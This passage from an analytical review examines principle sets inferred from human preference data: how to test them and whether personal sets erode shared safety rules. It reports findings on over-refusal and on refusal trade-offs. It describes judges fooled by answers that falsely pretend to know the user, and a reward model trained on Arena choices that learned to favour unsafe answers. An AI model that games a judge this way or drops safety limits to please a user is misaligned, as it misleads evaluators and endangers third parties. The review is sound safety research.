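Suppose a researcher tests principle sets in this way with 50 annotators from each of two regions. They infer a set for each region and measure how much better each set predicts unseen choices from its own region than from the other. They then shuffle the region labels among the 100 people, infer two new sets and measure the gap again. Each person's choices have to stay together, because splitting them would also remove differences between individuals and make the real gap look more unusual than it is. If 4 of 99 shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value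 is $(4+1)/(99+1)$, or 5%. The 99 shuffles take 198 extra runs, which would cost about $220 at the $1.10 per run that Findeis and colleagues paid for their Chatbot Arena sets, although larger groups would cost more.

Where several people judged the same items, a stricter shuffle is possible. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) keeps the responses to each item fixed and shuffles only the names attached to them, so differences between items can't produce an effect. The study measured features of the explanations that annotators wrote. On one dataset, VariErr, the annotator's identity explained an average of 3.9% of the variation in a feature, compared with 0.6% after shuffling. None of the 5,000 shuffles seems to have matched the real figure. People therefore have consistent habits, but each habit explains only a little of what they write.

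Neither test shows why people chose an answer. If people in one region are more often put off by curt answers, and curt answers are usually short, the principle "select the more detailed answer" could pass both tests even though those people were reacting to tone.

### The same words can give different verdicts

It is also unclear what a principle means once a model applies it. Clifford and colleagues divide the process into three roles. A *discoverer* proposes the principles. An *annotator*, which is a language model and would be more clearly named a "voting model", reads each pair and votes for A, B or "not applicable" under each principle. An *executor* then turns the list of principles into a verdict.

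The written list of principles has no rule for combining them. Suppose the principles favour bullet points, specific examples and professional language. Answer A does better than answer B on all three but gets an important fact wrong. A majority vote over the principles picks A. A language model may pick B for its accuracy, although accuracy isn't on the list.

Clifford and colleagues tested how much this matters with six models and three datasets. The table compares a language-model judge with three fixed rules on unseen choices. A priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate in training, and a decision tree learns a sequence of yes-or-no steps.

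| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with the judge, ICAI | Agreement with the judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Given the same ICAI principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs. The judge's accuracy fell by about two points between training and unseen choices, while the majority vote's fell by almost nine. This is probably because the judge fills gaps in the principles with its own preferences, which don't depend on the training data. Some of the accuracy that people credit to a set of principles therefore comes from the model applying them.

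ICAI+ reduces this problem by rewriting middling principles to make them more precise. The rewritten principles work better than unrewritten ones that passed the same filter. With ICAI+, a majority vote agrees with the judge more often and is only about one point less accurate than the judge, so a developer can use the vote, which anyone can check, instead.

Different models apply the same principle differently, and ICAI+ barely changes this. When two models both considered an ICAI principle relevant to a pair, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time. When one model voted twice, its votes matched 80.5% of the time. For ICAI+ principles, agreement between models was 73.0% (rounded in the paper's abstract). Models agreed on whether a principle applied slightly less often for ICAI+ (80.9%) than for ICAI (82.8%). Exceptions may be part of the reason. A principle that favours complete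 information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy" leaves the voting model to decide when detail is excessive.

Weak models cause much of the disagreement. On the ICAI principles, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78% to 80% of the time, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others only 65% to 67% of the time. Newer models might do better, but a small, cheap model running personal principle sets will probably apply some principles differently than a stronger model would.

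### Comparing sets by their verdicts

These results make it risky to compare two groups by reading their lists of principles. One group's list might include "concise and to the point" and the other's "avoids repetition and filler". An executor might give the same verdict on almost every pair using either principle, even though the wording suggests two outlooks.

Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on PRISM with two models and got two different-looking lists of principles from the same people. DeepSeek's list includes principles about understanding the user's concern and focusing on personal relationships. GPT-4o-mini's favours inviting the user to elaborate and giving "practical cashflow management advice". When each model judged by its own list, the lists reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of unseen choices. If the lists had come from two countries, readers could easily have mistaken the difference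 for a cultural one.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two principle sets give the same verdicts. Two sets that are each right about 66% of the time could agree on nearly every pair or on as few as 32%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Measuring their agreement requires applying both sets to the same pairs with the same executor and counting the matching verdicts. The two regional sets that Findeis and colleagues inferred do give different verdicts. On group A's pairs, group A's set was right 77% of the time and group B's 50%, so they disagreed on at least a quarter of those pairs on average.

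Two groups can have identical inferred principles but mean different things by them. Suppose both groups' choices lead to "select the more respectful answer", but one group means formal language and the other means not lecturing the user. A single judge will apply the principle the same way for both, so at least one group will often get answers it finds disrespectful. Identical lists can also produce different verdicts on different models, so someone who moves a personal set of principles from one assistant to another may not get the same behaviour.

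### When a judge rewards the look of personalisation

Researchers often ask a language model whether an answer suits a particular user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, show how this can fail. They told Qwen-3.5-27B to answer 100 prompts as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

| What the judge scored | Ordinary answers | Answers that pretended to know the user |
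|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.06 | 6.46 |
| Personalisation, with no user description | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| Personalisation, with a list of user traits | 4.87 | 5.48 |
| Personalisation, with a detailed persona | 0.81 | 1.78 |

The pretence made the answers worse overall but raised their personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89. Describing the user to the judge reduced the effect. Even with a detailed persona, answers with the pretence scored more than twice as high as those without it, though both scores were very low. This matters for methods such as POPI, whose main evaluation gave the judge each user's persona. POPI's trained summaries also beat untrained ones, so a personal manner probably doesn't explain all of its advantage.

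The APM benchmark removes the reward for pretending. It creates simulated users whose traits show in how they write, such as being enthusiastic or anxious. A random table $C$ then determines which style of answer each trait goes with. If $a_u$ lists a user's traits, the user's preferences are $p_u = C a_u$, and an answer $y$ earns

$$r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\, J_j(y)$$

where $J_j(y)$ is the judge's score for how strongly the answer shows style $j$. The entries of $C$ are as likely to be positive as negative. If the judge gives every elaborate answer a 9, that adds 9 points in the runs where enthusiastic users like elaborate answers and subtracts 9 in the runs where they dislike them. Over many runs, a model that ignores the user averages exactly zero, however biased the judge is. Stereotypes don't help either, because the link between traits and preferences changes each time.

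The best of the three methods tested predicts a user's strongest style preference from past prompts and adds a matching instruction to the model's prompt. With two past prompts per user, its answers beat ordinary ones for about 64% of users, excluding ties (1.79 wins per loss). The share rose to 69% with four past prompts and 74% when the researchers supplied the correct preference. A model can therefore infer something real about a user, but it makes many mistakes. The result covers only writing style and simulated users. Because those users' preferences were assigned at random, the test also removes any link between how people write and what they like to read, which a real assistant could use.

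### How someone could misuse a group set

Findeis and colleagues warn that many lists of principles can fit the same choices, so someone could cherry-pick one that supports a discriminatory claim. They stress that a principle may correlate with people's choices without having caused any of them, and that a set of principles describes one dataset, not how its annotators think in general.

Inferred principles are easy to cherry-pick. ICAI gives different lists on different runs, so a person can run it repeatedly and publish the least flattering one. They can also split annotators by region, religion, age and every combination of these until they find something striking. The sustainability result shows how little distortion this would take. Annotators' dislike of answers about sustainability varies by country, and someone could make the insulting claim that people in one country reject environmentalism,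 when the same choices might equally show that they dislike irrelevant advice. Both statements could have a high reconstruction accuracy.

Findeis and colleagues say that ICAI is very unlikely to find every harmful bias in a dataset, so a company couldn't use a list with no harmful principles to show that its annotators' choices were free of prejudice.

Anyone who publishes a set of principles for a group should also publish the lists from every run, the rejected candidates with their coverage and accuracy, and the other ways of dividing people they tried. Choosing the groups before looking at the results would prevent some of the worst abuses.

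### Tests before a set is used

A developer should first check that the set predicts choices that were not used to infer it. A judge given the set should predict these choices better than the same judge given no principles, the pooled set, or a set of the same length inferred from another person or group. The last comparison is the most informative because it shows whether the set contains anything specific to the people it is supposed to describe. A group's set should also pass the shuffling test and predict the choices of members whose data was not used to infer it.

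The developer should then change the executor and count how many verdicts change. Even a single model doesn't always give the same verdict twice, so the developer shouldn't expect perfect agreement. But if a majority vote and a language model often disagree, or two capable models do, the developer should rewrite the principles responsible before claiming that the list explains how the assistant behaves.

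To test people's reasons, the developer should write down the most plausible rival explanation for each important principle and create new pairs for which the two predict different choices. For the nonsense prompt, the pair would be a short, friendly answer and a long, dismissive one. For sustainability, the prompt would ask about something to which the environment is clearly relevant. The developer could learn more about a person's reasons from ten such pairs than from 50 ordinary ones. The form should also let people say that they can't decide.

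People should see the principles inferred for them, but asking whether they agree isn't enough. When Bell and colleagues showed participants single principles from the GCAI and ICAI sets, average personal agreement was 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5, although the principles came from other people's data. A harder test is to show people their own set beside a stranger's and ask which one describes them. If they can't tell, the set may still be acceptable to them, but it isn't specific to them.

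Nine recorded choices from a user are too few to run the first of these tests. Until more choices are recorded, the developer can keep using the pooled set of principles and ask the user directly about the one or two that would change the most answers.

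## Whether separate sets weaken shared safety rules

A principle set can pass all these tests and still be dangerous to follow. If someone regularly chooses answers that help them harass an ex-partner, an accurate personal set will favour such answers, and better inference will make the assistant more useful for harassment. A group's set can similarly turn a shared prejudice into a rule. A pooled set at least gives other people's choices some weight, so a developer who infers separate sets may lose protections that everybody relied on.

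### Arena users' dislike of refusals

Ordinary preference data already contain rules that many developers would consider unsafe. When Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to Chatbot Arena, three of the five features with the largest effects on people's choices were potentially unsafe, and a dislike of refusals had the largest effect. The table lists this dislike with related features, including some from HH-RLHF and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

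| Dataset | What the answer does | Effect on its predicted chance of being chosen | Pairs with this feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |

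In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had usually declined a toxic request and the other had often produced unsafe content. Annotators overwhelmingly chose the second model's response. The effect for sexual content remained when the researchers controlled for refusals, so some annotators apparently wanted the content itself.

The four examples that Movva and colleagues publish are all requests for fiction. One is for a script that dwells on the body of a child cartoon character. Another is for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints at having eaten the other passengers. Many people would approve of a model refusing the first but see little harm in the second, yet both count as the same kind of choice. None of the four is a request for instructions that someone could use to hurt another person.

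To test how much these choices matter, the researchers trained a small reward model on the Arena data and evaluated it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe answers. The researchers then reversed the recorded choice in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. With 1,000 choices reversed, the safety score rose to 46.2%, while scores for other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. Before filtering, the Arena releases contained 100,000 and 140,000 choices, so the reversed choices were probably a small share of the data.

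The same reversal changed Arena's rankings of language models. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Apparently, some models had ranked highly partly because they refused less often.

The repaired reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Its score also depends on which answers the benchmark's creators considered safe, and an Arena user who wanted the plane-crash story might disagree with them.

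Nobody in this experiment inferred separate sets or gave them to users. The 31-point effect is an average across all Arena visitors, so the experiment is evidence against relying on pooling for safety. A pooled set inferred from Arena could easily include a principle that favours fulfilling requests over refusing them, although ICAI happened to miss that preference. A set inferred from HH-RLHF annotators would probably favour refusing violent or illegal requests. Separate sets could therefore make some people's assistants safer, and other people's more dangerous, than a pooled set would.

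An inferred principle can also weaken shared safety rules if its wording is too broad. Suppose a user has made 50 choices between pairs of answers. In eight of them, one model refused to write a gruesome scene for a horror story, and the user picked the other model's answer. The principle "Select the answer that fulfils the request" applies to 16% of the pairs, enough to pass ICAI's coverage threshold, and matches all eight choices. It accurately describes this user's taste in horror fiction, but it isn't limited to fiction, so an executor could also apply it when the user asks how to make a nerve agent.

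### Disagreement about what is unsafe

Defenders of separate sets can reply that a single safety rule also imposes somebody's view. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few paid annotators shape a model that millions of people use. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. Kirk and colleagues call this *implicit personalisation*, because the developer has fitted the model to particular people without saying so.

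The safety ratings in DICES support this reply. Everyone judged the same conversations, so their disagreements can't come from having seen different material. The disagreements don't look like carelessness either, since Sorensen and colleagues found these raters more predictable from their earlier ratings than people clicking at random would be.

The tolerant and sensitive clusters among these raters both had reasonable standards. If a developer writes one rule for everyone, a rule that suits the sensitive cluster will give tolerant raters refusals they find pointless, while a rule that suits the tolerant cluster will expose sensitive raters to replies they consider unsafe. The same problem arises with the kind reply to a flat-Earth claim, which younger and older raters judged differently.

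These disagreements are about matters such as rudeness, false claims and evasive answers. They don't show that reasonable people disagree about instructions for making a nerve agent, so they are a much better reason to make rules about offence adjustable than to make every safety rule adjustable.

Raters sometimes disagree because some of them notice harm that others miss, rather than because their tastes differ. For example, someone in the group that a joke insults may recognize a slur that other raters don't. If a developer responds by giving the minority its own principle set, that set will protect only people who already understood the problem.

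### A common floor with an adjustable layer

Many researchers want to keep some rules the same for everyone and let people change the rest. The fixed rules form a *common floor*, which no group or personal set may override. Kirk and colleagues proposed an early three-tier version in 2023.

Tier one contains restrictions that follow from national or supranational law, such as bans on terrorist content, child sexual abuse material and threats of violence. The company that provides the model must enforce them. Tier two contains restrictions or requirements chosen by that company or by another company that builds an application on the model. For example, an application might have to present several viewpoints when someone asks whether to legalise cannabis. Tier three contains the user's own preferences, such as wanting a rude or sarcastic assistant.

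A lower tier can't override a higher one. If tier one forbids advice on making bombs, a user's tier-three preferences can't permit it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the model should mostly refuse requests that break a tier-one rule, but may answer those that break a tier-two rule with a warning, an explanation or an offer of support.

They want limits because of eleven risks. Six affect the individual user: the effort of giving feedback, over-reliance, reinforced biases, profiling, treating the model as a person, and loss of privacy. Five affect society: unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, lost jobs, and environmental harm. A floor of shared safety rules deals best with malicious use, such as adapting a model to produce misogynistic comments in bulk. It does little about over-reliance, because a lawful and polite assistant can still replace a user's own judgement.

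In a later version of the argument, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, describe the user's freedom as whatever remains inside several overlapping limits. In symbols, that is

$$Z = C \cap L \cap O$$

where $C$ is what the model is able to do, $L$ is what the law permits, $O$ is what the developer allows, and $Z$ is what the user may personalise. The set $O$ differs between developers. One might let users choose far-left or far-right political views, while another permits only centrist ones. A user who finds one company's limits too tight could then switch to another company, but would still face the same legal limits.

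Both versions are weakest on how to fill the middle tier. Kirk and colleagues say in the 2023 paper that illegal content clearly belongs in tier one, but they leave open which principles a company should use for everything else.

### Where adaptation belongs

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that a model should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They treat these limits as constraints, so no amount of user satisfaction justifies breaking them.

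The difference between a constraint and a strong preference is easy to see in symbols. Let $s_u(y)$ be how well an answer $y$ suits user $u$, and let $F$ be the set of answers that respect the floor. An assistant with a personal set and a common floor should choose

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in F}\ s_u(y)$$

A developer might instead subtract a penalty for harm, $h(y)$, and choose the answer with the highest $s_u(y) - h(y)$. Suppose a harmful answer scores 10 for the user and has a penalty of 3, while a safe answer scores 4 and has no penalty. The harmful answer is chosen, 7 to 4. A constraint would exclude it from $F$, however well it suits the user. A refusal always respects the floor, so the assistant has at least one permitted answer, although Kazeev and Phan regard refusal as a last resort.

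A developer can lose this protection by putting the safety rules in the same list as a user's personal principles. If the executor takes a majority vote, one principle against helping with weapons is outvoted by three that favour complete, direct and uncensored answers. The developer needs to apply the safety rules first, preferably with a model that doesn't read the personal set, and then use the personal principles to choose among the remaining answers.

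Kazeev and Phan want models to adapt a great deal above the floor. A model should adjust its language, formality and assumptions to the user. For example, it shouldn't use US law to answer whether a contract is enforceable merely because its training data contain a lot of US law. Its recommendations should also adapt where people reasonably weigh values differently, as with individual ambition and duty to family. They treat a disagreement over values as open to adaptation if no external benchmark makes one side straightforwardly correct and both sides respect accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness.

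They object to adaptation when a widely held local view would violate the floor. They cite surveys showing that about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. In the European Union, 68% of people agree that bribery and the use of connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. People can agree with that statement without approving of bribery. But those who live with corruption may prefer an assistant that helps them get by, and a group set inferred from their choices could turn a common way of coping into standard advice.

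Kazeev and Phan overstate how much their four requirements exclude. An accurate assistant would tell a parent about the evidence that physical punishment harms children, but Kazeev and Phan note that hitting a child at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. A parent who knows the evidence and still values obedience more has made a moral judgement that no accuracy benchmark can correct. Instructions for making a weapon can also be accurate, honest and competent. Kazeev and Phan accept that models still need safety limits on lawful but harmful answers, and those limits require a judgement about harm that the four requirements don't provide.

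### What OpenAI fixes and what it leaves adjustable

OpenAI already divides behaviour in a similar way in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, which cover such things as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. Everything else is a default that they can change.

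OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of default. Guideline-level defaults, such as tone and style, can change in response to hints, so a model may become more casual because the user writes casually. User-level defaults, such as truthfulness and objectivity, change only when someone explicitly asks, because OpenAI wants any change in factual stance to be visible rather than to happen gradually through guesses about what the user would like.

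Under that distinction, picking one answer over another is a hint, even if a user does it 200 times. A personal principle set inferred from those choices could therefore make an assistant briefer or more sarcastic, but not politically one-sided. The user would have to ask for one-sidedness in words, or perhaps approve a principle requiring it.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the document was reorganised around underlying values, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that style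 should depend on each user's preferences, inferred from the user's comments and context. A model still mustn't adopt a particular perspective merely because the user seems to want to hear it.

The revision therefore gives personal principle sets more influence over style without giving them control over objectivity. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old.

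Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the new examples. Users who have said they are committed Democrats should get both sides' arguments about a US Supreme Court decision unless they have explicitly requested a partisan view. Another user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should check once and then order it. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking. In this second example, the stored preference applies only where it serves its purpose, a limit that the principle inferred from horror stories lacked.

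The Model Spec describes what OpenAI wants, and current models don't fully follow it, as CNA notes. In March 2026 OpenAI released test scenarios to check whether its models follow the document. A similar check for personal sets would have to repeat the tests with many different sets, because a model that follows the shared safety rules by default may not do so after reading a list of someone's preferences.

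### Three requests from one user

Suppose a user's personal set contains three principles: "prefer blunt, sarcastic answers", "prefer medical answers without warnings" and "prefer the answer that fulfils the request". All three predict the user's later choices well. The user asks for comments on a cover letter, then asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, then asks how to build a bomb. The table shows where each proposal would place the rule that applies to each request.

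| Request | Kirk and colleagues | Kazeev and Phan | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic comments on a cover letter | User's choice (tier three) | Surface adaptation | Guideline-level default |
| Medical answer without warnings | Company's choice (tier two) | Presentation can change, facts can't | Style can change, truthfulness needs an explicit request |
| Bomb instructions | Fixed (tier one) | Below the floor, or a separate safety limit | Hard rule |

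The cover letter case is easy to decide because the sarcasm affects only the user, who can turn it off. A company might still forbid sarcasm in an application that its staff use to write to customers, because the customers would receive the rude messages.

The medical principle combines a preference about style with one about content. The user may be tired of being told to consult a professional at the end of every answer, and the assistant can reasonably drop that sentence. But taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of serious bleeding, and an answer that leaves this out is bad medical advice. Kazeev and Phan would judge the answer by its effect on the user's health, however much the user liked it. The assistant can satisfy both the user and the floor with one blunt sentence explaining why the two drugs shouldn't be combined without a doctor's approval. A hospital could also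 use tier two to require a referral to a pharmacist, even if a general-purpose assistant didn't.

If the shared safety rules work, the assistant refuses the bomb request without applying the third principle. It can still refuse in the blunt, sarcastic tone the user prefers, since that tone doesn't conflict with the rules.

A harder case is a user who writes thrillers and wants a scene in which a character builds a bomb. The assistant can describe the character's fear and surroundings without giving working quantities, but in practice the model still has to decide how much technical detail is too much. Clifford and colleagues found that language models often disagree about how to apply the same written principle, and a safety floor written in words has the same problem. A developer who wants the floor to hold firmly needs to include many borderline examples and test the model on new ones.

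### Who sets the floor

Basing the floor on law gives it more legitimacy than basing it on a company's preferences, but laws can also enforce a majority's view. Kazeev and Phan report that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. If an assistant took its floor from local law in one of them, it might have to withhold advice that gay users need, and a personal set couldn't restore that advice. In their later paper, Kirk and colleagues also mention supranational rights frameworks as a source of limits. Where these conflict with national law, a company has to decide which to follow or whether to operate in that country.

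As a partial answer, Kazeev and Phan suggest that when a law requires a model to leave something out, the company should read the law as narrowly as it can and tell users about the omission where that is legal. If a law requires a model to state something false, no answer satisfies the floor, so the company has to obey or leave the market. This approach protects honesty but may not get the missing advice to the person who needs it.

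Companies will have to make most of the other decisions, and a limit set by the provider of a popular model applies to every application built on it. OpenAI lets any employee comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, gathers public feedback and publishes the result, but its own staff approve the final text. The public can read and criticise the shared rules, which is an improvement on hidden rules, but cannot vote on them.

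A public vote could give the public some of that power. But if it used the group-aware scoring from Anthropic's public process, the larger group could veto the rule that a small group needs most. Kazeev and Phan instead propose that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it.

Kazeev and Phan concede that their floor comes from a particular tradition. They defend it by arguing that each part is judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This defence works well for factual claims but less well for deciding which outcomes count as harmful, which is what most arguments about safety rules are about.

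Any set of shared safety rules therefore brings back the majority's view to some extent, though a shorter set limits the damage. One way to keep it short is to include only rules that protect people who can't protect themselves by changing their own settings. Someone who dislikes sarcasm can change their settings, so sarcasm doesn't need a shared rule. A rule against helping users build bombs should be shared because changing settings wouldn't protect the victims.

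### When the harm falls on other people

A person who chooses a personal set can accept risks for themselves but not for anyone else. Similarly, a group can't accept risks for people outside it, even if all its members agree. For example, if everyone who contributed to a group set thinks it normal to get a relative a job through connections, the assistant's advice will suit the user and the relative but harm a better-qualified applicant who had no part in choosing the principle.

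The people affected may even belong to the group. Children in a community that approves of physical punishment are members of it, but they don't compare chatbot answers. The group's principle set reflects the members who compared the answers, whose interests may differ from those of the members who live with the results.

Everyday requests raise the issue too. In one example Clubic describes, a user wants a birthday invitation, and the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. The model should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning Leo's sobriety to the other guests. A user who likes detailed, personal messages might have a principle that favours mentioning his sobriety, but Leo's privacy should still come first, even though he isn't the user.

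In their later paper, Kirk and colleagues cite John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm others. This principle is hard to apply because a model often has no way to determine where its answer will end up. A user may keep a demeaning joke in a private conversation or post a thousand versions of it. A developer could reasonably let the assistant discuss or explain such a joke but have it refuse to produce hundreds of comments ready for posting. That rule would still permit some private uses that the developer dislikes and fail to prevent some public ones.

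Before using a group's set of principles, a developer could at least generate answers under it and ask people outside the group to judge the answers that concern them. If members of a neighbouring religious group find that the set makes answers about them much more hostile, the set's high accuracy for its own group does not excuse that hostility.

### Echo chambers

Separate sets could also reduce people's contact with facts and arguments they would rather avoid. Both papers by Kirk and colleagues list polarisation among the risks. Their evidence comes mainly from social media, news and recommendation systems, along with the finding that language models tend to repeat users' opinions back to them. Neither paper measures how personalised assistants affect what people believe.

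Inferred lists could create an echo chamber even for someone with a mild bias. Suppose a user sees 50 pairs in which one answer is kinder to their political party, and picks that answer in 30 of them. A principle favouring the kinder answer gets 30 correct votes and 20 incorrect ones, for a score of +10, which may be enough for a place on a short list. An ICAI list has no weights, so an executor that follows this principle will pick the kinder answer every time, even though the user picked it only 60% of the time.

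The user may then find it hard to change the rule by making different choices. If the assistant gives only answers that favour the party, both answers in each new pair will favour it, so the user's choices can't show that they have become more critical. Kirk and colleagues describe a related problem in recommendation systems, where people can rate only the items the system has shown them. A developer could counter this by occasionally showing answers that don't follow the personal set.

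However, people don't always prefer answers that take a side. In PRISM, where annotators often raised controversial subjects, Movva and colleagues found that a neutral tone without partisan language raised an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by 9 percentage points, while asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8. Sets inferred from those annotators might well include a principle that favours neutrality. But leaving out one side's arguments had no measurable effect, so annotators may have rewarded a balanced tone more than balanced content. These effects are also averages, and the people most likely to end up in an echo chamber are probably those who differ from the average.

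Personalising only low-risk features such as formatting would remove the most direct route to an echo chamber, but style can still affect content. For example, a user who wants every answer in 50 words may get a summary of a court decision that covers the majority's reasoning but has no room for the dissent. An assistant without a personal set can also echo users who state their opinions in the prompt, so the fair comparison is with that assistant rather than an ideally balanced one.

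### A study that could detect fragmentation

A study of separate sets should measure safety and shared information separately, since either could get worse without the other. To measure safety, researchers could take several hundred personal and group sets and run the same bank of harmful and borderline requests under each, with and without a separate safety floor. They would then compare the results with those from a pooled set and from no set. Researchers can do this part entirely in a laboratory, so no user would receive a dangerous answer.

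Researchers should report the violation rates of the worst sets as well as the average. Suppose that, of 1,000 personal sets, 990 lead to a harmful answer on 1% of the test requests and ten do so on 60%. The average is only 1.6%, but ten people have assistants that will help them with most harmful requests. Researchers should also look at which principles caused the failures, and test each set on many requests. If a set's true violation rate is 1%, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 300 independent requests.

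For shared information, the researchers could ask every assistant the same factual and political questions and check how often two assistants contradict each other or leave out different important facts. Language models vary even when nothing about the user changes, so the measure should subtract that variation:

$$\text{fragmentation} = D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}}$$

Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is the share of questions on which the assistants of two different users disagree in substance, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the share on which one assistant disagrees with itself when asked twice. If the figure is close to zero for facts but the answers differ greatly in tone and length between users, the adjustable layer is working as intended. A large figure for facts would be direct evidence of fragmentation. On political advice, some difference is acceptable if users asked for it, so researchers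 should separate explicit requests from inferred preferences.

Giving people different answers doesn't necessarily change what they believe. To test whether it does, researchers need to randomly assign volunteers to assistants that follow a pooled set of principles, a personal set that covers only style, or a full personal set, all with the same shared safety rules. Random assignment matters because people who seek out a partisan assistant may already differ from those who don't. After several months, the researchers could compare how accurately participants answer factual questions, how well they can state the other side's arguments, and how hostile they are to people who disagree with them. They should also record what else participants read, since an assistant may have little influence on someone who gets most of their news elsewhere.

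Finding no difference in a trial of 50 volunteers would provide little reassurance. The researchers should decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy or understanding would worry them, and recruit enough people to rule out a loss of that size.
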